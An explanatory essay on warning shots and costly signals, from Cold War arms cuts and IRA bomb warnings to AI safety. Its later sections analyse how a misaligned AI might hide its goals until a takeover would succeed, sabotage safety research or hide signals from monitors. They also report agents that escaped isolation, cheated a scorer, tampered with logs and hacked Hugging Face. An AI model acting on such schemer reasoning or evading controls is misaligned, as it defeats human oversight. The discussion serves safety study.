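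Mikhail Gorbachev made a much larger concession in December 1988. He told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whether or not the West reciprocated. The Soviet Union would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and remove units equipped for crossing rivers under fire.

An army needs tanks and river-crossing equipment near the border to launch a surprise invasion of Western Europe. An expansionist Soviet government would lose more by giving them up than a peaceful one would, so the cuts were a signal of goodwill. They were also a commitment, because they made such an invasion harder. The Soviet Union could take the risk because its nuclear weapons still protected it from attack. East and West began new talks on conventional forces in March 1989 and signed a treaty in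 November 1990.

The cuts alone don't explain why American leaders came to see the Soviet Union as less hostile. A year earlier, Gorbachev had signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, and in May 1988 President Reagan had said in Moscow that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. The next American president, George H. W. Bush, nevertheless spent months reviewing policy before he responded. In late 1989 the Soviet government let allied communist governments collapse without sending in troops. An expansionist government would have been much less willing to accept that than the loss of six tank divisions, so it was probably stronger evidence of peaceful intentions than the cuts were.

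### Reasons to doubt a concession

Gorbachev may have cut his army because the Soviet economy could no longer support it. If so, an expansionist leader might have done the same, and the cuts are weak evidence of Soviet intentions. They would still largely work as a commitment, because an army with fewer tanks near the border is less able to invade, whatever the reason for withdrawing them.

Intentions can also change after a government has proved them, since a leader may die or lose power and the next one may want something else. How much this matters depends on the stakes. In the example with the 5-point sacrifice, Column needs only a 25 percent chance that Row will cooperate, so it should return cooperation even if Row's government is quite likely to change its mind. In the security dilemma with l at 9, the required chance is 95 percent, so even a modest risk of a new leader makes the signal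 worthless. Destroying weapons that take years to rebuild offers better protection here, because the other side would have time to notice the rebuilding and respond.

A third objection is that exploiters lose little by making small concessions. Kydd's model shows when this is a problem. If trust is very low, an exploiter has little hope of deceiving anybody, so even a small concession may not be worth making. Once each side thinks there is an even chance that the other is trustworthy, the first round has to matter at least as much as the second to expose an exploiter. Otherwise the exploiter will cooperate in the first round and wait for the more valuable second one. A rival that has made many small concessions may therefore deserve less trust than its record suggests, and the other side should ask for commitments before the stakes become large.

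Finally, a hostile observer can explain any concession away as a trick or a sign of weakness, and to some extent this is reasonable. Suppose a trustworthy government is eight times as likely as an exploiter to make a particular concession. An observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the government was trustworthy should raise that to 47 percent, well above the one-quarter that Column needs. An observer who began at 1 percent should rise only to about 7 percent and keep defecting. A second concession of the same strength, if it is independent evidence, would raise that to about 39 percent. Only an observer who began at zero could never change their mind. Yoder and Haynes's most suspicious players did become more trusting after a partner cooperated, but not by enough.

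## Warning shots as signals between opponents

A government can also try to restrain an adversary by threatening it. A warship may fire a shell across an intruder's bow before firing at the intruder itself. The shell does no harm, but the intruder learns that the warship has a working gun and a crew prepared to use it. The crew missed on purpose, which suggests that they would rather not sink anybody, and the intruder still has time to turn round.

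People also use "warning shot" for an event that unintentionally reveals a danger. Discussions of AI safety usually use the phrase this way. A small leak at a chemical plant is a warning shot in this sense if it alerts the owners to a fault that could cause a disaster. The leak may be good evidence, but nobody chose to send it, and nobody is offering to hold back if the owners respond. The receiver of a deliberate warning shot, by contrast, has to work out what the sender wants and will do next.

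### Threat and assurance

Schelling pointed out that a threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stop only if they think the speaker won't shoot once they stop. If the speaker will shoot anyway, the person gains nothing by stopping and, as the think tank Defense Priorities notes, may be more vulnerable for having done so.

Whether the receiver should withdraw depends on both the threat and the assurance. Suppose the receiver loses 4 by withdrawing and 20 from a fight, whether or not it has withdrawn first. Let p be the chance that the sender attacks if the receiver stays, and a the chance that the sender attacks even if the receiver withdraws. The receiver's expected loss is 20p if it stays and 4 + 20a if it withdraws, so withdrawing is better if p exceeds a by more than 20 percentage points. A receiver who puts p at 50 percent and a at zero should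 therefore withdraw, while one who puts p at 90 percent and a at 80 percent should stay, although the threat is much more credible.

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that senders often get into this second position. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book, he calls this problem the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more credible and severe also make its assurance less credible. For example, troops on the border make an invasion more likely if the other side refuses a demand, but they may also make it more likely if the other side agrees.

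This kind of assurance differs from the reassurance that a government offers by scrapping its tanks. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* points out that a government making a threat wants to seem dangerous, not harmless. It wants the other side to believe that the danger applies only to those who refuse its demands.

According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of Pauly's book, strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. Pauly attributes this to weak assurances, but the figure alone doesn't show that he is right. Targets may doubt the threat or find the demand too costly, and those most willing to give in may do so before anybody threatens them. Pauly bases his case on studies of nuclear disputes with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

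Missing on purpose is some evidence for the assurance that the sender would rather not fight, because a sender who wanted a fight would have kept the advantage of surprise. It is weaker evidence for the threat, because a bluffer never meant to attack and so has no surprise to lose. The receiver therefore has to judge the threat by other evidence, such as the sender's weapons and what the sender did after earlier warnings.

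The sender's own payoffs matter too. Unlike players in a simultaneous game, the sender sees whether the opponent has withdrawn before deciding whether to attack. It will keep its word if it prefers to leave a withdrawn opponent alone. In von Neumann's view of the Cold War, attacking was better even against an enemy that was holding back, so neither side could have made a believable promise not to attack.

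### When to warn and when to strike

Suppose a sender must either attack an intruder at once or warn it first. If the sender attacks at once, it loses 10 in the fight. If it warns and the intruder stays, the intruder has time to prepare, and the sender loses 15 in the fight. If the intruder withdraws, the sender loses nothing. The sender would lose 20 by letting the intruder stay unopposed, so it will fight if the intruder ignores the warning.

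| Sender's cost | Intruder would heed a warning | Intruder would ignore a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike at once** | 10 | 10 |
| **Warn first** | 0 | 15 |

If the intruder heeds a warning with probability h, a sender who warns loses 15(1 − h) on average. Warning is therefore better than striking when h exceeds one-third, which is the extra loss from giving up surprise (5) divided by the total loss from a fight after a warning (15). If the loss from a fight after a warning were 18, the probability of withdrawal would have to be above 44 percent. If it were only 11, a probability of 10 percent would be enough.

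The argument for warning has four premises:

1. Both sides would rather see the intruder withdraw than fight.
2. The warning costs the sender some surprise, but not too much.
3. The intruder can tell the warning from an attack and from a bluff.
4. The intruder is better off if it heeds the warning than if it ignores it.

If all these conditions hold, the warning can produce restraint on both sides, even between enemies who care nothing for each other. The receiver returns the sender's restraint because it is better off doing so than fighting.

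### Cases where a premise fails

Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, studied why militant groups and governments sometimes warn of their attacks in advance. Each premise fails in at least one of his cases.

Some attackers don't want the target to withdraw. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought from about 1969 to 1998 to end British rule in Northern Ireland, often telephoned warnings before it bombed shops and offices. It gave none when it meant to kill a particular soldier or police officer, because a target who was warned would have left.

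Sometimes surprise is too valuable to give up for a warning. In 1945 the United States had two atomic bombs ready to drop on Japan, and its aircraft had to deliver them in daylight. Officials feared that a specific warning would help Japanese air defences stop the mission. The director of the bomb project also wanted the shock of surprise. American aircraft dropped leaflets warning of air raids on 35 cities, but the leaflets did not mention atomic weapons. As Brown points out, a vague warning like this preserves most of the attacker's surprise but is of little use to the people below.

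In Gaza in 2008 and 2009, people could not always tell which warnings were real. Israel sent telephone messages and leaflets before many air strikes, but some of the strikes never came. A United Nations report described people who ignored later warnings because earlier ones had been false, with fatal results. Israel also used "roof knocking", dropping a small bomb on a building before destroying it. A small bomb is hard to mistake for a bluff, but these bombs killed some of the people they were supposed to warn.

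The same report describes people who had little to gain by complying. Some Israeli messages told residents to move to city centres, which Israel had already bombed, so the residents had no good reason to think they would be safer there. In terms of the earlier calculation, a was high, and a more frightening message would not have helped.

### When a warning weakens the threat

Giving up surprise can also remove the sender's reason to fight. Suppose that, in the example, the sender loses 12 instead of 20 if the intruder stays. Before any warning, the sender would rather fight and lose 10 than give way. After a warning, the sender would lose 15 by fighting, and so would rather give way. An intruder who knows this will ignore the warning. The sender should therefore strike without warning, although both sides would have preferred a withdrawal.

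The sender can solve this problem by bringing up reinforcements along with the warning. Suppose moving them costs 2 and reduces the cost of a later fight from 15 to 11. The sender now does better by fighting than by giving way, so the threat is believable. The sender loses 2 if the intruder withdraws and 13 if it stays. Warning is better than striking at once if the chance of withdrawal is above 3/11, or about 27 percent.

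The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, analyses moves of this kind, such as mobilising troops or sending a fleet. Because these moves are expensive, they signal that the sender is serious. They are also commitments, because they change what would happen in a war. This makes fighting less attractive to the opponent and gives it a better reason to withdraw.

Slantchev concludes that such threats can make war less likely than other means of coercion do, but that token ones tend to fail. Sending a small gunboat may show that a government is displeased, but it gives the other side little to fear. Powerful states may therefore have to send far more force than the dispute seems to justify. The expense can itself lead to war, because a government may decide that fighting would be cheaper.

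Reinforcements can also make the assurance less credible. An army large enough to make the threat believable may also be large enough to conquer the opponent after it backs down. In the earlier calculation, reinforcements help only if they raise p by more than they raise a.

### The IRA's telephone warnings

On 15 June 1996 the IRA parked a truck holding a 3,300-pound bomb in the centre of Manchester, where at least 75,000 people were shopping. The IRA then telephoned a warning that gave the location, a description of the truck and the approximate time of the explosion. Police had about 90 minutes to clear the area. The bomb did roughly £1 billion of damage and injured more than 200 people, but killed nobody.

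An IRA warning differed from a shot across the bow because the bomb was real and the IRA meant it to explode whatever the police did. The two sides remained enemies, but both wanted to keep bystanders alive. The IRA could not empty a city centre by itself, so it relied on the police. In return, the warning gave the police a better chance of defusing the bomb.

In Brown's model, a group warns when X + G is greater than D₁ − D₂. X is the political harm that the group would suffer from killing bystanders. G is the government's loss from the evacuation, which the group counts as a gain. D₁ is the damage expected from a surprise attack, and D₂ is the damage expected after a warning. For example, if a warning reduces the expected damage from 10 to 7, the group benefits from warning if X and G together exceed 3.

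Brown interviewed eight former IRA members, six former police or army commanders, seven journalists and two officials. The IRA members said they depended on local people for food, shelter and places to hide weapons, and that some supporters turned them away after attacks that killed civilians. American donations also mattered to the IRA, and they fell after "Bloody Friday" in July 1972, when the IRA set off 19 bombs in Belfast within 80 minutes. It had given warnings for most of them, but the police could not deal with so many at once, and nine people died.

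To find out whether the same reasons applied elsewhere, Brown collected reports of 8,413 bombings of civilian targets by 37 groups between 1970 and 2012. His assistants found enough information to classify 4,670 of them, and his main statistical analysis used 3,223. Groups that held territory or had the support of a foreign government were less likely to warn. This fits his explanation, since such groups depend less on the goodwill of local people. The Shining Path, a Maoist group that controlled parts of rural Peru, warned before only one of 255 bombings. Religious groups were not clearly more or less likely to warn than secular ones.

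The data have serious gaps. News reports may leave out a warning, particularly when nobody was hurt. Brown also excluded failed attacks, and police are more likely to find and defuse a bomb when there is a warning. The actual share of bombings with warnings could be quite different. The interviews are also biased, because former IRA members have an obvious motive to describe the warnings as humane. One senior police officer said that some bombs had such short fuses that only the bombers could escape, so the warning merely gave the IRA an excuse afterwards.

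### Codes and witnesses

The IRA usually telephoned its warnings to a third party, such as a newsroom or the Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline for people in distress. The third party then called the police. This made the caller harder to trace and provided a witness. Several IRA members suspected that the police would ignore a warning and let people die to discredit the IRA, though none could name a case. If a journalist had written down the time and the message, the police would have to answer for any failure to act.

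IRA callers also used secret code words. The officers whom Brown interviewed said that they had no list of these words and investigated every warning, although many people believe that the words allowed the police to ignore hoaxes. One bomb disposal expert recalled that the London police received up to 200 hoax calls a day, at least 50 of them with supposed code words. When the newsroom recognised a word, however, the police expected a real bomb or an ambush and so searched for longer.

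Intelligence officers thought that the IRA's code words mattered most in diplomacy. The IRA's leaders used them to authenticate messages to the British government as well as bomb warnings, so the government could tell that a ceasefire offer came from people who controlled the bombers.

Callers for ETA, an armed group that sought the Basque Country's independence from Spain, used a recording of a woman's voice with a distinctive distortion. Before attacks on beaches and railways, ETA left a map of a large area for a newspaper or an emergency service to collect. Shortly before the explosion, a caller said which part of the map the bomb was in. Without the call, the police could not use the map to find the bomb early.

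### Can hoaxes make warnings more truthful?

Brown claims that prank calls can make a militant group more honest. Suppose a group has no bomb in place. If it gives a false warning that empties a city centre, it gains 10 from the evacuation but loses 4 in credibility. If a prankster would cause the same evacuation anyway, the group gains nothing by lying. With a 10 percent chance of a prank, the average gain from lying is 9, which is more than the 4 lost, so the group should lie. If the chance rises to 70 percent, the average gain falls to 3, and the group should keep quiet.

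The police know that there is a real bomb on one day in five. If the group warns every day, a warning leaves their estimate of the chance of a bomb at 20 percent. If the group warns only when there is a bomb, and pranksters call on 70 percent of the other days, a warning raises that estimate to about 26 percent. More pranks have made the warning slightly more informative.

Once there are enough pranks to keep the group honest, more pranks only confuse the police. The argument assumes that the police keep responding, because a false warning that they ignore gains the group nothing.

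The evidence for the claim is weaker than the logic. Laboratory experiments by other researchers had failed to confirm a similar prediction, and Brown relies on his interviews with members of the IRA and ETA. Both groups tried to make their warnings distinguishable from pranks. In the model, this should have made lying more attractive, because a prank would no longer have the same effect as a false warning from the group. The IRA did lie on a large scale. In December 1991 it threatened London's main railway stations. One small bomb went off, but the threat stranded about 450,000 commuters.

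ETA sometimes gave misleading warnings to lure police into ambushes, but it avoided pure hoaxes. Its former negotiator explained that ETA wanted the police to believe its warnings after the 1987 bombing of the Hipercor supermarket in Barcelona, when ETA had given a warning, the police had searched badly, and 21 people had died. The interviews show that a group may stay honest to protect its credibility, but they don't establish that pranks made either group more honest.

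### Strikes announced in advance

Governments sometimes announce an attack so that it will do less harm. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan just off the Chinese coast. After weeks of heavy fire, it announced in October that it would spare the island's airfield and landing places on even-numbered days. Soon it stopped firing on those days altogether. It later filled the shells with leaflets, and the routine lasted until 1979. Brown suggests that China wanted to keep a political quarrel going without drawing in the United States, so it had almost nothing to lose by giving up surprise.

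Iran has twice given notice before firing missiles at American forces. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran alerted the Iraqi government shortly before attacking the Al Asad air base in Iraq. The troops took shelter and nobody at the base died, but more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. President Trump did not order another strike.

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Officials told reporters that Iran had alerted Qatar and the United States beforehand, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for the early notice. The Americans had already moved most of their aircraft away, and Qatar closed its airspace before the attack. Air defences stopped nearly all the missiles. One hit the base, but nobody was hurt. Trump announced a ceasefire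 between Israel and Iran a few hours later.

These strikes let Iran's leaders tell their own public that they had hit back, while giving the United States less reason to escalate. But it is hard to know how much the advance notice mattered. In 2025 the United States had already bombed the sites it wanted to hit, and Trump may have wanted a ceasefire anyway. Giving notice also makes the attack a poor demonstration of strength. An opponent who shoots down nearly every missile may conclude that the sender is restrained, or that it is weak and would be safe to attack again.

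A harmless result also depends partly on luck. A missile aimed at an empty building can miss it, and an opponent on alert can make a mistake. Hours after the attack on Al Asad, Iranian air defences that were expecting an American response shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

### The case against warning shots by police and civilians

Most American police departments forbid warning shots. A bullet fired into the air or the ground may hit a bystander. Other officers may think that the suspect has fired and start shooting. The suspect may also fire back, thinking the shot was meant to kill.

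Another objection is that a warning shot may be unnecessary. American police may generally shoot only to stop an immediate threat of death or serious injury. An officer facing such a threat has no time for a warning, and one who does have time can usually shout it. A shot is then better than a shout only if the higher chance of surrender outweighs the added danger. In the earlier example, where a fight after a warning means a loss of 15, a shot that adds an expected loss of 1 would have to raise the chance of surrender by about 7 percentage points.

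A warning shot might sometimes work when a shout does not, because a suspect may not hear or understand the shout, or may doubt that the officer is willing to shoot. German federal law normally requires officers to give a warning before using a gun, and a warning shot can count as that warning. In 2017 eleven American police organisations published a model policy that permitted warning shots under strict conditions. The officer must already be justified in using deadly force, must have a definite and safe target for the shot, and must believe that the shot will make it less likely that the person has to be shot.

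Civilians who fire warning shots in self-defence take a legal risk as well. Many American courts treat firing a gun near somebody as deadly force even if the shooter meant to miss. The shooter then has to justify using deadly force, and a prosecutor can argue that somebody in real danger would not have aimed away. In 2012 a Florida court sentenced Marissa Alexander to 20 years in prison for firing a shot near her estranged husband, who she said had threatened her. Nobody was hurt. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions on self-defence, and she later accepted a plea bargain. In 2014 Florida changed its law to protect people who threaten force when they could lawfully use it.

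## Would a misaligned AI give a warning

Researchers in AI safety worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. If such a system became powerful enough to threaten humanity, people would need to find out while they could still stop it. Many hope for a warning shot, an event that exposes the danger without causing a catastrophe. A system that plans ahead would deliberately expose itself only if it expected to gain by doing so, which depends on how people would respond.

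### Humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein modelled this conflict in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Humanity and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humanity attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

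Humanity attacks by switching the AI off or retraining it, and the AI attacks by using, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons to take away people's power to interfere. The payoffs are those of the standard prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

People gain by switching off a system that uses resources for things they don't value and that might one day overpower them. The system can't pursue any goal once it is off, so it gains by disabling the people who could switch it off. The model assumes an attack on a passive opponent is decisive. It also assumes the AI is roughly as capable as people, so neither side is sure to win a fight.

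Threatening the AI with a fine would achieve nothing, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. It would make people worse off by about as much as it made the AI better off, so the AI would expect them to ignore it as soon as they felt threatened.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell people a cure for a disease in return for computing power. Both sides would gain from peace, and an AI with property would have something to lose if it broke the law. People could still vote to confiscate its property, but would then lose the benefits of future trade.

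The gains from trade have to be large enough. Like the bonus for mutual cooperation, they must be worth more than the 2,000 that each side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Alternatively, each side may come to depend on the other so much that a successful attack is worth less. Suppose the AI needs people to build and repair its data centres, and people need the AI to run much of their economy:

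| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity ignores** | 4,000, 4,000 | 0, 3,000 |
| **Humanity attacks** | 2,000, 0 | 500, 500 |

This is an assurance game. Humanity should hold back if the AI is more than 20 percent likely to hold back, and the AI should hold back if humanity is more than 33 percent likely to do so.

Peace is rational, though, only if each side does better by keeping it than by attacking a peaceful opponent. If the AI could get 4,500 by attacking a peaceful humanity, it would attack no matter what people did, so people would attack too.

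### When one side becomes far stronger

An AI that needs people today may not need them in a few years. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such a shift in power can prevent a bargain that both sides want.

For example, suppose humanity and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by going to war. Humanity has a 70 percent chance of winning today but only a 20 percent chance next year. Humanity can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting today. The AI offers to let humanity keep 65 permanently, which is better for both sides than war. But next year the AI could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 35. Humanity could then keep at most 30. If humanity foresees this, it should reject the offer and fight now.

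Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities so that the balance of power changes less. He also expects both sides to misjudge their chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. His analysis covers only systems with roughly human-level power. He says strategic models of conflict don't apply to a system far stronger than humans, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

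*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that promises people a good future if they let it become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The page advises people to refuse. Humans sometimes keep promises even when they no longer benefit, probably because their ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly. Training is unlikely to give an AI the same instinct. Once the AI is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise, so it also has no practical reason to keep it.

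Even if the AI could bind its future self, people couldn't check that it had. The site compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should pay only if it is more than 80 percent likely to work. A seller who can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, avoids this problem by reading the other program's code. But nobody can read a young AI well enough to know what it would do as a superintelligence.

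Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In his model, an AI that wants to make paperclips can buy zinc from people or steal it. If people can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, it steals less so that they will stay. If they can't leave, a patient AI still lets them keep enough to go on producing, like a ruler who collects regular taxes instead of plundering. An AI with no long-term interest in people may even pay in advance for goods they have yet to make, since it can't steal what doesn't exist. The worst outcome therefore requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor leave.

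Unless people can punish theft, this argument depends on their producing something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. A superintelligence with its own robots might do better by using people's land and energy itself. Thompson's argument is more convincing for the period when AI still needs human labour, which is also when Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most likely to work.

### The argument that there will be no warning

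If a misaligned AI can expect to become much stronger, it has a reason to stay quiet until then. The argument has four premises:

1. The system wants control, or wants something that control would help it get.
2. It knows that if it revealed this, people would retrain it or switch it off.
3. It can hide its goal and wait, and it expects its chances to improve.
4. It can tell when an attempt to take control would succeed.

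If all four are true, the system will behave well until it is ready. People won't see a failed attempt first, because the system won't try if it expects to fail.

The second premise is a case where the receiver believes the signal but has no reason to cooperate in return. With Salib and Goldstein's original payoffs, people attack even an AI they expect to be peaceful, and an AI that admits to being misaligned only makes attacking it easier.

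The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the argument in the comments on a 2020 blog post about how similar future AI systems will be to one another. Hubinger thought a warning was unlikely. He argued that if the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, its many copies could all turn on people at once, in a way people could not recover from.

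Shah replied that this would require AI systems to go suddenly from barely being able to deceive anybody to coordinating a successful revolt. If their abilities grew gradually, people would catch some clumsy deceptions first, just as they catch some human liars.

Kokotajlo denied that a jump was necessary. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they have enough support to win, even if that support grows slowly. He distinguished between the abilities to take over, to deceive, and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If AI systems develop the last two first, their first takeover attempt will probably succeed.

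Shah agreed that there might never be a failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he expected people to learn from smaller incidents. He gave rough probabilities for several kinds:

| Incident | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm, mostly lost trust** | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| **Moderate harm, comparable to a crime** | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
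| **Major harm** | An AI secretly plans and carries out the bombing of a building | 60% |
| **Failed takeover** | An AI tries to seize control of the world and fails | 20% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that abilities grow without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant amount of work.

The remaining disagreement was largely about how people would respond to smaller incidents. Kokotajlo thought developers and governments would become only moderately more careful, while Shah expected them to become much more careful unless they were already being very careful.

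Kokotajlo seems right that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a warning. But his argument depends on every dangerous system being good at hiding and at judging its chances, and a single careless one could alert people to the others.

### Systems that can't afford to wait

A system that acts only when it is 90 percent sure of success will still fail one time in ten, even if its estimates are accurate. If it overestimates its abilities, it will fail more often. This is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, but not a reason to rely on a warning, because one success could end human control.

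The third premise is also doubtful, because developers regularly replace their systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers early schemers, which are systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable successors will soon make such a system obsolete. It can then get what it wants only if a successor gains control and either shares its goals or chooses to reward it.

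An early schemer is unlikely to share its successor's goals or to have an agreement with it. Two misaligned systems may have quite different goals, especially if developers change the training data between them, and the schemer can't make an agreement with a system that doesn't exist yet. It could try to pass on its goals by secretly influencing its successor's training, but this would probably be hard, since its developers failed to give it the goals they intended even though they could work openly.

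A system with little time left may take risks that one with more time would avoid. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of seizing control now, but only a 2 percent chance of benefiting from a successor's takeover if it waits. It should try now. The attempt would fail 19 times out of 20, so people would probably get a warning. But the system might instead sabotage safety research to help its successors, and people might never notice.

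### Paying a system to reveal itself

Developers could also offer the system a reward for disclosing that it is misaligned. Suppose again that it values control at 100 and has a 2 percent chance of gaining it later if it stays quiet, so staying quiet is worth 2. If developers offer a reward worth 10, and the system thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will deliver it, disclosure is worth 3. The system should therefore disclose its misalignment, even though it thinks the developers will probably break their promise.

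If the system has a 2 percent chance of later control, an offer worth 10 is attractive when the system thinks the offer is more than 20 percent likely to be honest. At a 5 percent chance of control, that threshold rises to 50 percent. At a 10 percent chance of control, even a certain reward of 10 is no better than waiting. Developers therefore need to make the offer early, unless the system would value a modest reward nearly as much as control of everything.

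The objection to bargaining in *If Anyone Builds It* is weaker here. The young AI in its example receives power first and has to keep its promise later, whereas an early schemer can reveal itself first, leaving people to keep their promise afterwards. The site also allows that weaker AIs may keep deals.

Redwood Research suggests paying through a donation to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The AI might spend the money on computing power to reflect on its values, or give it to a cause it favours. In return, it could demonstrate how it deceives people, report security flaws it has found, explain the secret signals its copies use, and stop sabotaging research.

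A confession is hard to verify, because a harmless system that has read about a reward for confessing may confess too. Developers should therefore pay for evidence that a harmless system would struggle to provide, such as a demonstration that it can reason without its monitors noticing. A promise to stop sabotaging research is harder to check. Redwood Research suggests keeping most of the money in trust until better tools can show whether the AI kept its word, but this won't appeal to a system that wants its reward soon. A strategic system could also choose what people learn from its apparent failures.

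The AI also has reasons to doubt people. It has no legal standing to enforce a contract, and developers sometimes train AI systems on false information, so the offer could be a trick. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI, because people keep whatever it tells them, while it normally forgets the conversation. A larger offer can offset some of this doubt, but one that is too generous may seem less believable.

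Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that people can overcome these problems. Developers could pay promptly whenever an AI can immediately show that it has kept its side of a deal, which would give later systems evidence that developers keep such promises. They could also set up the foundation before they need it. By spending money on a legal body to pay AI systems, a company would send a costly signal of good faith.

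### A warning to rival developers

A warning might also change how AI developers treat each other. Suppose two companies each choose between pausing to work on safety and racing ahead. If they ignore the risk of disaster, they may face the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which a company gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 for pausing alone. Each company then gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race.

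Now suppose an incident convinces both companies that any race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster, which would be worth −15 to each of them, including one that had paused. Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. The other payoffs change in the same way:

| After the warning | Other pauses | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | −3 |
| **Race** | 1 | −2.2 |

The warning raises the perceived risk above 10 percent, so the expected gain from racing alone falls below the value of a joint pause. The game is then an assurance game, and each company should pause if the other is at least 29 percent likely to pause.

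Some people who deny that the race is a dilemma may have a different view of the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if one company races but 40 percent if both do, because competition makes them careless. If both race, each then expects −5.4, which is worse than the −3 from pausing alone. Each company should pause whatever the other does, and companies that race are making a mistake. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if what a company gains by getting ahead outweighs the danger it adds for itself.

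The warning has to convince both companies, because one that doesn't believe it will keep racing. A public incident is therefore more useful than one a company keeps secret. A warning could also encourage racing by showing how powerful AI has become. If the incident raised the value of racing alone, before the risk of disaster, from 5 to 10, racing alone would be worth 5 even with a 20 percent risk, and the companies would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

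### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible.

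OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted secret information that would help them cheat on the test (KTVU, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). In August, a team from two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a more detailed account, which reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other (METR, 2026).

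Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face became part of this research into the scorer.

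The agents were trying to get a good score, and they did a great deal of harm in the process. They weren't trying to tell people anything, so the attack was an informative failure rather than a signal. The account also doesn't suggest that they were seeking control over humanity.

The attack is therefore little evidence for or against the argument that a patient schemer would give no warning. Such a system would probably have taken the test honestly and left Hugging Face alone. The attack supports Shah's prediction that AI systems would do something comparable to a crime before any of them tried to take over. It also shows that people can get useful warnings from systems that aren't trying to hide their goals, though those warnings may not reveal a more careful system.

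There are other explanations of the agents' behaviour. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told KTVU that people had decided to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Readers commenting on a copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed the test. The report estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the test's programs could not be broken into in the intended way, which may have pushed the agents towards cheating. These explanations matter for deciding who is responsible, but developers still need to know that an ordinary instruction and a badly designed test can lead to an attack on another company.

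The investigators' conclusions about motive are also tentative. They couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI could remove material from their report. To read the records, they relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last.

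### The response so far

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and kept its own researchers from using it. The precaution was understandable, but one LessWrong commenter worried that it would teach future systems not to get caught. The second premise of the no-warning argument also predicts this response. A system that learned of it would have more reason to hide, unless developers also offered something in return for disclosure.

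The company also slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and rose significantly faster after the attack. Its researchers also relied more on agents over the year. The median researcher's daily agent use reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. These are OpenAI's own figures, and more hours of safety work don't necessarily make its systems safer.

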